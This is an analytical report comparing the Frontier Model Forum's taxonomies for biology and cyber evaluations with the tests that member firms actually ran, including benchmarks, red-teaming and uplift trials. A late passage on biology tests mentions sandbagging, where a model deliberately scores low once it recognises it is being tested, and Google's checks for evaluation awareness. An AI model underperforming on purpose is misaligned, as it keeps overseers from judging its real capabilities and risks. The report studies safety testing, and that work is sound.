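### Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

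The Frontier Model Forum says that an evaluation can combine several of its methods, though most existing studies use only one. Even so, the labels for individual tests are hard to reconcile.

Cybench is the clearest case of inconsistent labeling. The Forum includes it in a table of benchmarks that member firms have cited, but the appendix labels it as a CTF exercise and a cyber range exercise, not as a benchmark. Cybench is a fixed set of tasks taken from CTF competitions, so both "benchmark" and "CTF" are reasonable labels. The cyber range label is harder to justify because the tasks are separate puzzles rather than one long attack on a network.

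The appendix has other inconsistencies of this kind. The Forum labels Validation Benchmarks, a set of web-hacking challenges from the security company XBOW, only as a CTF. It labels CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications, only as a capability benchmark. Both require an agent to break into a website, and the Forum's definitions don't explain why they belong under different methods. The appendix also lists CyberGym, another capability benchmark, twice under slightly different titles, so a count of tests by method would include it twice.

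The confusion arises because "CTF" and "range" describe what the model has to do, while "benchmark" describes whether the set of tasks is fixed so that everyone can run the same one. The Forum could have recorded these two properties separately. Cybench would then be listed as a fixed set of CTF puzzles, and a firm's private collection of puzzles as a CTF that other firms could not run.

Firms looking for a test that all six could run need to know which tests are fixed and available to everyone. The taxonomy's label "CTF" covers both Cybench, which is public, and puzzles that a firm has kept private, so the label alone doesn't help them identify a common test.

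SWE-bench Verified raises a problem with the other axis. It gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and checks whether the model's fix passes the project's tests. The Forum includes it in its table of cited benchmarks, and a note under the table in the PDF labels the benchmarks "offensive cyber benchmarks". The web version has the same table without the note.

Including SWE-bench Verified is defensible because a model has to understand why a program fails before it can repair it, and that understanding is useful for finding flaws to attack. In its advice on threat models, the Forum suggests that companies might use the benchmark to help judge whether a particular threat is feasible. But a high score is weak evidence that a model can break into anything, because the model never has to turn a bug into an exploit, get past a security measure or choose a target. Most people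 who use the ability it tests also want it for fixing their software.

The biology scheme puts scientific reasoning in a separate domain from hazardous biological knowledge, so readers can tell an ordinary research task from one about weapons. The cybersecurity scheme has no domain for general ability, so a test of ordinary programming has to go under assistance with cyber operations or be left out. The Forum may have thought the two too hard to separate, since, as it points out, the same skill in finding a vulnerability serves attackers and defenders. But general programming is further from an attack than searching for vulnerabilities is, and the Forum could easily have added a second domain for it.

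### Evidence for a threshold decision

The Frontier Model Forum's cybersecurity report, unlike its biology brief, gives advice on how to combine test results. The Forum recommends that firms use several evaluations and other sources of evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, because one result is unlikely to be conclusive. It concedes that it "remains unclear which precise combination of evidence is needed".

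Most member firms' thresholds describe a model that either lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or can carry out a whole attack without human help. The Forum lists five abilities that may be strong signs of either. The first is helping to plan an attack. The next three are finding a new zero-day exploit (one for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about), developing complex malware, and gaining more control over a system than an intruder first had. The Forum counts these three whether the model helps a person or works alone. The fifth is attacking a hardened target from start to finish without human help. For each ability, the developer should ask whether the model does the task significantly better than other available resources would.

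These five abilities don't match the six skills. Social engineering and tool usage have no counterpart among them, and an attack from start to finish draws on most of the skills. The Forum refers readers to its appendix for advice on testing the five abilities, but the appendix sorts published tests by method and doesn't say which ability each one measures. A developer that wanted to test for complex malware would have to read the sources to find a suitable evaluation.

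The Forum's list also combines the question of whether a model can carry out an attack by itself with the question of how much it helps a person do so, and the two need different evidence. If an agent can find and exploit a zero-day by itself, a beginner who can start the agent may not need much skill, so success is relevant to both kinds of threshold. But an agent that gets stuck halfway could still greatly help a person who knows how to get past that point, and only a controlled trial or a similar comparison would show how much. A firm that relied entirely on CTFs and ranges could therefore conclude with some confidence that a model had reached a threshold, but it would have weaker grounds for concluding that a model had not.

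AISI's Zero Energy result fits the Forum's idea of evidence from a hardened target, since the models compromised the network by themselves and without a planted route. Meta's threshold covers a very similar capability, attacking a well-protected corporate network. Under the Forum's advice, a developer would still want more than one such result before deciding, for example from a range with people defending it. The Forum also found limited consensus on what counts as good security practice, so one firm could call a target "hardened" that another would consider easy.

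*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, November 2024) had already set out a more exact way of combining evidence. It provides a structure for arguing that a model's cyber risk is acceptable because the model is not capable enough to be dangerous, and it requires a developer to state each claim and give the evidence for it. If the argument depends on the claim that a model cannot move through a network, for example, a reader can check which range exercise supports the claim and whether the testers gave the model good tools. The Forum asks for a "holistic" assessment, which is easier to carry out but much harder for an outsider to check.

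Buhl and colleagues' approach is useful only while models fail the tests. Once an agent beats the hardest cyber range available, a developer can no longer argue that the agent lacks the ability and has to rely on safeguards instead. The Frontier Model Forum expects tests of safeguards to stay useful longer than capability benchmarks, but warns that safeguards can become less effective as attackers find new ways around them.

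### Changes since February 2026

The Forum does not appear to have replaced or revised the cybersecurity taxonomy. Its list of publications had no newer one as of 10 September 2026. The closest entry was a July brief on testing models in several languages for advanced cyber risks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The main addition since then is the jailbreak rating framework of November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compared it to CVSS, the system security teams use to rate the severity of software flaws. The framework grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. It doesn't classify tests, so it doesn't change the February taxonomy. But firms could use it to score what their red-team exercises find, which the taxonomy doesn't let them do.

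## What member firms have tested in biology

The appendix to the biology brief lists 18 documents that firms had published before the taxonomy existed, three from 2023 and 15 from 2024. The Frontier Model Forum labelled each document with one or two methods.

| Author | Documents | Benchmark | Red-team exercise | Controlled study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
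| Meta | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Non-members | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |

Six documents have two labels, so the three method columns add up to 24.

Member firms account for five of the six controlled-study labels, and RAND's study accounts for the other. Non-members account for seven of the 12 benchmark labels, including LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench, which tests how well models understand laboratory protocols. This is probably because anyone can write a set of questions and run it on a released model, while a controlled study needs dozens of participants. A firm that wants the result before release also has to organise the study itself or pay someone to do it.

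Firms and outsiders already divided the work loosely, but the firms did not divide it among themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported controlled studies in 2024, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported benchmarks.

These figures count documents rather than tests, and some of the 18 documents only mention that a test took place. Meta's two entries both concern its Llama 3 family and may describe the same study. OpenAI's o1 model appears twice, in OpenAI's system card and in a joint report by the American and British AI safety institutes. The Forum calls its list non-exhaustive, so the zeros for Amazon and Microsoft mean that it listed no public document from either firm, and both may have tested privately.

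### Why the firms need similar evidence

By May 2025 all six firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, had published a threshold for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on biosafety thresholds found that these share one basic idea, with slight variations: a model reaches the threshold if it can help people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat significantly more than other resources available to them could. The Forum calls this "non-expert uplift".

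Firms could have chosen the compute thresholds described in the brief, which depend only on how much computation a developer used to train the model and so require no biology tests. These are easy to apply but a poor guide to danger. A threshold stated as a probability of harm would measure danger directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. Most firms compromised on capability thresholds, and a firm with one for biology has to find out what its model can do in biology. Six firms with nearly the same threshold would have wanted much the same evidence even if the Forum had never published a taxonomy.

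The thresholds differ in ways that affect test design. Amazon's threshold concerns a person without subject-matter expertise who can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Anthropic's concerned people with a basic scientific or technical background, funding, and up to a year. Google DeepMind's concerned an actor with few resources, and Meta's concerned small groups with low or moderate skill. Microsoft had three levels, and only the highest covered people with little skill.

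The firms also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021 and Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of the test. If 10 per cent of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 20 per cent with everything public today, and 25 per cent with a new model, the model would add 15 percentage points by OpenAI's standard and 5 by Amazon's. A single trial would need two control groups to serve both firms, and one group would have to work without any AI tools released since 2021.

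The Forum sees a drawback in each approach. If the baseline moves, each new model may seem to add little danger beyond the one before, even as the total danger grows. A fixed baseline may become a poor point of comparison as the world changes. The Forum left the choice open.

It did reach a "preliminary consensus" on evidence. A firm should combine several tests, and five abilities may be strong signs that a model has reached the threshold:

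- producing or judging ideas for biological threats through expert-level scientific reasoning
- helping someone acquire materials and equipment
- helping with the design and formulation of a weapon, for example by troubleshooting protocols
- helping with its release
- carrying out biological research independently.

In an appendix to the thresholds brief, the Forum matches testing methods to these abilities. It recommends benchmarks and representative laboratory tasks for independent research, red-team exercises with biosafety experts for ideas, and uplift studies for troubleshooting by non-experts. Uplift studies may also give some insight into acquisition and release. The appendix provides part of the map from threats to tests that the Forum had promised five months earlier, but it doesn't name any test or identify any gap.

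### What the firms test now

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) divides its biology tests into those for the "High" threshold, those for the "Critical" threshold, and "informational" assessments. The Forum's brief gives OpenAI's definitions of the two thresholds as of May 2025. High meant that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical meant that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could itself complete the whole engineering cycle without human help.

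Several tests in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card were new to the blogger Stephen Turner, including one called Bio-Probe (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Since the results were unpublished, the model could not have learned them from published papers.

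EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and implement new prediction methods in computational biology, on subjects such as protein stability and gene regulation. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. It reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead toward dangerous research that nobody has anticipated.

An outside organisation, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage assessment to check its findings, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated instruments, handled samples, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data, with no human guidance once the run had started. OpenAI acknowledges that it doesn't yet have even an indicative threshold for a worrying result.

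OpenAI also tried a new kind of red-team exercise. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to seek sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They kept their prompts short and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

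More of OpenAI's tests appear in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026), which covers a model for the life sciences and names eight tests. Three have "protocol" or "troubleshooting" in their titles: TroubleshootingBench, Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting and ProtocolQA Open-Ended. A fourth covers knowledge of biological risks. The other four are narrower tasks about how the shell of the virus AAV packages its contents, what the protein SHP2 does, how coronaviruses enter cells, and how phages (viruses that infect bacteria) evolve together with plasmids (small loops of DNA).

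None of these evaluations appears from its name to be a controlled study, although OpenAI had run such a study with 100 people by January 2024. The evaluations for GPT-6.2 may differ, since GPT-Rosalind-6 is a specialised model.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports trials of how much the model helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons. It also reports expert red-teaming, two kinds of virology test, LAB-Bench, and questions about bioweapons. Other tests covered creative biology, computational biology, and evading companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders. Together, the tests cover all three of the Forum's methods, whereas the Forum's appendix listed only two for Anthropic's 2024 model card.

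By late 2026 Anthropic had turned to testing whether a model could replace extremely specialised expertise. MCNAIR's outside review of how Anthropic judged chemical and biological risk for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both human-run and automated tests of this. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of was a "black-box" RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May 2026.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists a similar range of work in its contents pages. The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers threat models, assessments against two sets of capability levels, "additional static evaluations" (fixed sets of questions or tasks) and independent outside testing. Google separately tests its safeguards in these fields, including their resistance to jailbreaks.

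The table sorts tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models by the five abilities in the thresholds brief, with two more rows for tests that don't fit under a single ability. It doesn't cover Amazon, Meta or Microsoft, so it can't show whether Amazon or Microsoft began a new kind of test after the taxonomy appeared. Tests are benchmarks unless the table gives another method. The domains are inferred from each test's name or description using the Forum's scheme, and some are debatable.

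| Ability | OpenAI's models, late 2026 | Anthropic's models, 2025 unless dated | Forum domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Bio-Probe; exercise with two pandemic experts (red-team) | Creative biology | Scientific reasoning; hazardous knowledge (ideation) |
| Acquisition | Advanced Screening Evasion | Acquisition trials (controlled study); DNA synthesis screening evasion | Hazardous knowledge (acquisition); automated processes |
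| Design and troubleshooting | ProtocolQA Open-Ended; TroubleshootingBench; Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting; Virology Capabilities Test; the AAV, SHP2, coronavirus and phage tasks | LAB-Bench; multimodal virology; long-form virology; short-horizon computational biology; RNA sequence design (2026); Virology Capabilities Test (2026) | Scientific reasoning; hazardous knowledge (design, build) |
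| Release | None by name | None by name | Hazardous knowledge (release) |
| Independent research | EUREKA-Bench; simulated laboratory automation; ReproBAIT | None by name | Automated processes |
| Knowledge of threats | Biorisk knowledge | Bioweapons knowledge questions | Hazardous knowledge |
| Several at once | Manual assessments by virologists (red-team) | Expert red-teaming at two risk levels | Hazardous knowledge |

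OpenAI built Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench, and FutureHouse built LAB-Bench, which includes the original ProtocolQA. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI before release. It describes Advanced Screening Evasion as its own benchmark, and it also ran the Virology Capabilities Test, the manual assessments and ReproBAIT, in which an agent tries to reproduce published biological AI tools.

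None of these tests mentions release, the fourth ability on the Forum's list, in its name. The general question sets on biorisk and bioweapons and the expert red-teaming may still cover it. Firms may also have good reasons to test it less, since someone has to make a pathogen before they can release it.

### Which tests are common

The Virology Capabilities Test is the clearest example of a common test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) charts many models' scores on it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score highest, both at about 60 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for human experts. The scores exclude questions that a model refused, so they measure the models' knowledge rather than what the public can get from them. SecureBio produced the scores, so the chart doesn't show two firms running the same test, but it does provide the direct comparison of rival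 firms' models that a common test should.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have drawn on the same virology questions. Anthropic's 2025 card includes "multimodal virology", and OpenAI's addendum includes "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting". Both tests probably derive from SecureBio's, which is also multimodal, meaning that questions can include images. Even so, the two firms' tests aren't identical, because selecting every correct statement from a list is a different task from picking a single answer, and the same model could get quite different scores.

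Anthropic ran LAB-Bench on Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI uses an open-ended version of the benchmark's ProtocolQA section, which is probably harder than the multiple-choice original. Readers therefore can't compare the two firms' scores, even though both tests draw on the same material.

In other rows, OpenAI and Anthropic test the same ability with different materials. Both have a set of questions about biological threats. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model on getting past DNA screening, and Anthropic reported a test of the same skill in 2025. For biological design, OpenAI has tasks about virus shells and protein function, while Anthropic has tasks about RNA sequences. The design tests are harder to substitute for one another, because a model could be good at predicting how a protein behaves but poor at designing RNA.

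Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench are internal to OpenAI, so no other firm runs them. Bio-Probe would be especially difficult to copy, because its value depends on the 21 results staying out of training data, and every firm that received them could leak them. The Sequitur simulation would be easier to share, because an outside organisation built it and could offer it to other developers.

This pattern suggests that firms are duplicating each other's work more than dividing it. If OpenAI had handled virology testing for all members, Anthropic would have had little reason to report two virology tests of its own in 2025, and Google would have had little reason to assess its own model against two sets of levels in 2026. A firm could still have dropped an individual test because a rival runs it, without telling anyone.

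A test missing from a system card would be weak evidence of such an arrangement. Anthropic revised its frontier AI framework in February 2026, and according to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it now also publishes regular risk reports on all its models. A test no longer in Anthropic's system cards may have moved to a risk report.

### Signs of the Forum's influence

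The firms still group their biology tests under their own headings rather than those of the biology taxonomy. OpenAI uses High and Critical, Google uses its two sets of capability levels, and Anthropic used its own safety levels for its 2025 tests. This makes sense because a firm deciding whether a model has reached a threshold needs to see all the evidence for that threshold together, whatever the method or domain.

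The Forum's categories are easier to recognise in SecureBio's report, which divides its benchmarks into knowledge, agentic and refusal benchmarks. These correspond closely to the Forum's three kinds. The report also links the words "pre-release testing" to the Forum's general brief. A link like this in a member firm's system card would show adoption, but SecureBio is not a member of the Forum. The link also concerns the general idea of testing before release, so SecureBio may have arrived at its three kinds of benchmark independently.

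Bio-Probe even more closely resembles an example in the Frontier Model Forum's later brief. In May 2025, the brief gave "predicting the results of unpublished experiments" as an example of the scientific reasoning that firms should look for, and eighteen months later OpenAI reported a test of almost exactly that. OpenAI may have followed the brief, but it could just as easily have influenced it, since the Forum wrote the brief after discussions with experts from its member firms, including OpenAI. The exercise with two pandemic experts also fits the Forum's advice to use expert red-teaming to test for threatening ideas, but OpenAI could also have copied Anthropic, which was already using expert red-teaming in 2025.

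The thresholds brief is therefore more likely than the taxonomy to have shaped testing, because it specifies which abilities a firm should look for. The taxonomy only provides names for the tests a firm chooses.

### Other reasons the tests changed

Much of the change since 2024 is due to more capable models. In 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help described in Anthropic's novice threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution. According to MCNAIR, by September 2026 Anthropic was treating several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI reached a similar position. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models meet the High threshold for biology and chemistry.

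Once a firm accepts that its model has reached a threshold, it has less use for further evidence. Another trial with novices would be expensive and would probably not change the safeguards. Wrongly assuming that a model is safe could contribute to a mass killing, which is much worse than inconveniencing some biologists by wrongly assuming it is dangerous. This weakens the argument that firms still need such trials to check whether they were right, although the 2026 trial with 153 novices supports that argument, since it found no clear benefit from AI models of mid-2025.

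The firms' attention has therefore moved to experts and new weapons, where the evidence is harder to interpret. Anthropic uses "CB-1" for capabilities relevant to known weapons and "CB-2" for those relevant to new ones. It judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. In November, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

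Benchmarks have also become less useful as models have overtaken people. The Virology Capabilities Test could once show whether a model was still below expert level, but models now score almost three times as high as experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and it is hard to translate that rise into risk. SecureBio has since produced a version of the test that is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61 per cent on that version, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its lead over the experts.

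Newer models don't improve consistently. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than earlier models on questions about human pathogens but worse on molecular biology and highly specialised biology. Mowshowitz noted that it scored slightly lower on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold and slightly higher on those for Critical. The differences may be noise. He also worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can because it recognises that it is being tested.

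Google now tests for "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which has its own heading among the tests for weapons of mass destruction in its report on Gemini 4 Argon. In its 2024 advice on elicitation, the Forum assumed that a model would show its full ability if testers gave it good enough prompts, tools and training. A model that recognises tests and holds back could score low on any of the benchmarks in the table, and a firm would need a different kind of check to detect this.

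Firms have also changed how they release models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations Anthropic has approved, including some in biomedical research. A test of maximum capability applies to both forms, but a safeguard evaluation of Fable shows little about what an approved user could do with Mythos. Anthropic needs separate evidence about those users that biology benchmarks can't provide, such as how carefully it checks them.

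## What member firms have tested in cybersecurity

The Frontier Model Forum has partly compared its member firms' cybersecurity tests. Its February 2026 report has a table that lists nine public benchmarks and the member firms that had cited each one in a system card, model card or technical report. Anyone comparing the firms' biology tests has to go through their system cards one by one.

| Benchmark | Year | Firms that cited it |
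|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | 2025 | OpenAI |
| CyberGym | 2025 | Anthropic |
| CyberSecEval 4 | 2025 | Meta |
| CTIBench | 2024 | Amazon |
| Cybench | 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Meta |
| CyberMetric | 2024 | Amazon |
| SecBench | 2024 | Microsoft |
| SECURE | 2024 | Amazon |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |

Only one firm had cited each of the other seven benchmarks besides Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, and no benchmark had more than three firms.

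### How much the benchmarks overlap

Three of the six firms cited Cybench and three cited SWE-bench Verified, with Anthropic the only firm to cite both. As a result, six of the 15 possible pairs of firms have a benchmark in common, and no pair has more than one. Microsoft has none in common with any other firm.

The overlap within each pair is also small. Amazon cited four benchmarks and Anthropic cited three. Only Cybench is on both lists, so they shared one of six different benchmarks, or 17 per cent. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have the highest overlap, one of two, or 50 per cent, but only because Google DeepMind cited a single benchmark. The average across all 15 pairs is about 11 per cent, counting the nine pairs with no shared benchmarks as zero.

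Even this overstates how much the firms' cybersecurity testing overlaps, because SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can repair ordinary software. Without it, only three pairs of firms have a benchmark in common, and in each case it is Cybench.

Both shared benchmarks date from 2024, more than a year before the Forum published its cybersecurity taxonomy, and the firms had already cited them by then, so the taxonomy can't explain the overlap. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, which shows that rivals can adopt a member's benchmark without help from an industry body. But no other member had cited the latest of Meta's several versions of CyberSecEval. Each of the three benchmarks from 2025 had been cited by only one firm, perhaps because the others had had little time.

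Some of the seven benchmarks that only one firm cited test much the same thing. Amazon cited CyberMetric and Microsoft cited SecBench, and the Forum labels both as tests of security knowledge. In both CVE-Bench and CyberGym, an agent has to deal with real software vulnerabilities. The firms seem to have looked for similar evidence and picked different tests. One firm's testing also can't replace another's, because a score describes only the model tested. OpenAI's use of CVE-Bench, for example, gave Amazon no information about Amazon's models.

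### Counting by method instead

The report's appendix lists 43 public documents that mention tests of offensive cyber risk, not counting a second entry for CyberGym. The Forum gives each document one or more method labels. In this table, the benchmark column covers knowledge benchmarks, capability benchmarks and safeguard evaluations, and counts each document once.

| Author | Documents | CTF | Cyber range | Benchmark | Red-team exercise | Controlled trial |
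|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 32 | 10 | 5 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 20 | 8 | 28 | 2 | 2 |

The firms look much more alike in cybersecurity. Ten of their 11 documents include a capture-the-flag (CTF) test, and the exception is Meta's report on a model called Code World Model. Every firm except Microsoft has at least one CTF entry, so ten of the 15 possible pairs of firms have this type of test in common.

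How much the firms' tests overlap depends on what one counts. Ten pairs of firms used the same kind of test, six pairs cited the same benchmark, and three pairs cited the same benchmark about hacking. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), and the appendix gives their tests the same label, but OpenAI used its own internal collection of puzzles while Anthropic cited the public ones in Cybench.

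Other authors used CTFs less often, in ten of 32 documents, and used benchmarks in 24. Many were academics publishing a benchmark for others to use, whereas a firm's system card reports one model's results. The 32 documents also include a few papers from member firms, such as Meta's three on earlier versions of CyberSecEval, because the Forum lists those under the authors' names.

The biggest difference from biology is in controlled trials. Member firms had five of the six controlled-study labels in biology, but in cybersecurity Meta's paper on Llama 3 is the only member document with that label. The other trial in the table comes from CyberSecEval 3, which has the same five labels as the Llama 3 paper, so the two may describe the same study. Firms probably feel less need for human participants in cybersecurity because a software agent can attempt a whole cyberattack by itself, while a person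 still has to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon.

### Gaps in the lists

The Frontier Model Forum says neither list is comprehensive, and comparing them shows some of what is missing. Microsoft cited SecBench, but the appendix lists no Microsoft documents. OpenAI cited two benchmarks, but the appendix doesn't give any OpenAI document the benchmark label. Google's four documents all include CTFs, but the only benchmark listed for Google DeepMind is SWE-bench Verified, because the table covers only public benchmarks and leaves out any CTFs Google kept private.

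If each firm ran everything it cited, at least six pairs of firms have a benchmark in common, because uncited tests could add pairs but not remove them. Uncited tests could, however, raise or lower the share of benchmarks that a pair has in common. Going by citations, Amazon and Anthropic share one benchmark of six. If Amazon had also run CyberGym without citing it, they would share two of six. If it had instead run two private tests of its own, they would share one of eight.

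The Forum's table covers benchmarks that firms "referenced", which doesn't prove that they ran them. A firm may cite a benchmark only to explain why it chose another. The lists also omit scores, the tools each model had, and how much each result counted in the decision to release. A firm might run Cybench as a quick check and base its release decision on evidence it never published.

Two firms could also have exchanged CTF puzzles under their information-sharing agreement, and each would still have reported an internal test. Such an exchange would be sensible, because puzzles shared among only a few firms are less likely to end up in training data.

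### Why the firms look for the same abilities

All six firms' frontier AI frameworks list advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Frontier Model Forum sees their thresholds converging on two dangers: uplift for non-experts and autonomous attacks. The table below summarises the thresholds the Forum quotes, as of January 2026.

| Firm | Help to people | Attacks by the model itself |
|---|---|---|
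| Amazon | Material uplift for a moderately skilled person in finding valuable new vulnerabilities | Automating the exploitation of those vulnerabilities, as part of that help |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing sophisticated, destructive attacks | Automating such attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Not mentioned | Compromising a well-protected corporate network; finding and exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can fix them |
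| Microsoft | High: uplift for people with low to medium skill. Critical: uplift for people with low skill, or for experts against hardened targets | Only partial automation, at the medium level |
| OpenAI | Removing obstacles to larger cyber operations, with no skill level given | High: automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or carrying out novel attacks from a broad goal |

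Meta has a further threshold for widespread economic damage from scams and fraud, which doesn't fit either column.

The firms' thresholds agree less than the Forum's summary suggests. According to the Forum, almost all of them focus on uplift, but Meta's don't mention it in the wording the Forum quotes, and OpenAI's mention only removing bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't mention automation. Only Anthropic's and Amazon's clearly combine uplift and automation, and Amazon treats automation as something a model does for a person. The summary is fair for the six firms as a group, but several firms' thresholds cover only one of the two dangers.

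The firms' thresholds explain much of why CTFs are so common. Firms worried about automated attacks need to see what a model does when it has tools and a target, and a CTF is an easy way to do that. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI mention zero-days in their thresholds, and Amazon refers to new vulnerabilities, which means much the same. Even without a taxonomy, these concerns would lead firms to test whether models can find and exploit flaws.

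The thresholds don't specify which tests to use. The Forum says that developers choose tests based on their resources, how capable they expect the model to be, how mature the available tests are, and how they plan to release the model. These factors differ a good deal between firms. Developers may need only a set of knowledge questions to show that a small model for business customers is far from any threshold, but they need much harder tests for a leading model.

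For uplift, the tests match the thresholds poorly. Amazon and Microsoft specify the attacker's skill level in their thresholds, so the most direct evidence would come from a trial comparing people at that level working with and without the model. The appendix lists no such trial for either firm, but it lists one for Meta, whose quoted thresholds don't depend on anyone's skill. Amazon and Microsoft may have run trials privately, or they may rely on tests of agents, which show little about uplift when the agent fails.

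### How OpenAI's tests have changed

The appendix's newest documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta date from 2025, so the Forum's comparison mostly covers that year. Cybersecurity tests go out of date quickly. By April 2026, two months after the Forum published its table, Claude Mythos Preview had completed all of Cybench. The benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models, though it is still informative for firms with weaker ones.

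OpenAI's tests have changed almost completely. The automated cybersecurity tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) include neither of the benchmarks listed beside the company's name in the Forum's table. OpenAI had used CVE-Bench and its internal CTF collection to judge whether a model reached its High threshold, but retired both because models' scores had become too high to be informative. It also replaced a test called VulnLMP with newer automated tests and assessments led by experts.

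The replacements are harder because OpenAI now has to test for a higher threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded that the preceding models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and parts of exploits but could not autonomously attack a hardened target from start to finish.

OpenAI used six automated tests for GPT-6 Astra:

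| Test | Access | What it tests | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Public | Exploiting known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome | 41 flaws |
| ExploitBench, internal version | OpenAI only | The same, with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | Not given |
| SEC-bench Pro | Public | Finding flaws in two JavaScript engines | 183 flaws |
| ExploitGym | Public | Exploiting known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | 869 challenges |
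| SRE-Bench | Public | Working out what compiled programs do without their source code | 262 programs |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI only | Finding and exploiting flaws in software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 22 challenges |

All six tests mainly measure one of the Forum's six skills, vulnerability discovery and exploitation, which includes analyzing compiled programs. None focuses on social engineering, reconnaissance or moving through a network. The selection is narrow by the taxonomy's standards, but OpenAI evidently chose the tests to fit its Critical threshold, half of which concerns zero-day exploits, and did not try to cover the Forum's list.

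The new public benchmarks may not stay useful for long either. GPT-6 Astra got the maximum score on ExploitBench, even at the lowest level of reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. OpenAI first included SRE-Bench in Astra's system card. Astra solved all but two of the challenges (99.2 per cent) within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. SRE-Bench distinguished those two models well, but it has almost no room left to measure an improvement over Astra.

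ExploitGym leaves models more room to improve. The benchmark gives no credit for partial progress, and a judge checks that the model used the intended flaw instead of a shortcut. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra specialised for security work. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym, up from 32.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI lists ExploitGym among the public benchmarks it adopted, so other firms should be able to run it, although Bot Mutiny describes it as OpenAI's own evaluation.

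### Public tests and private replacements

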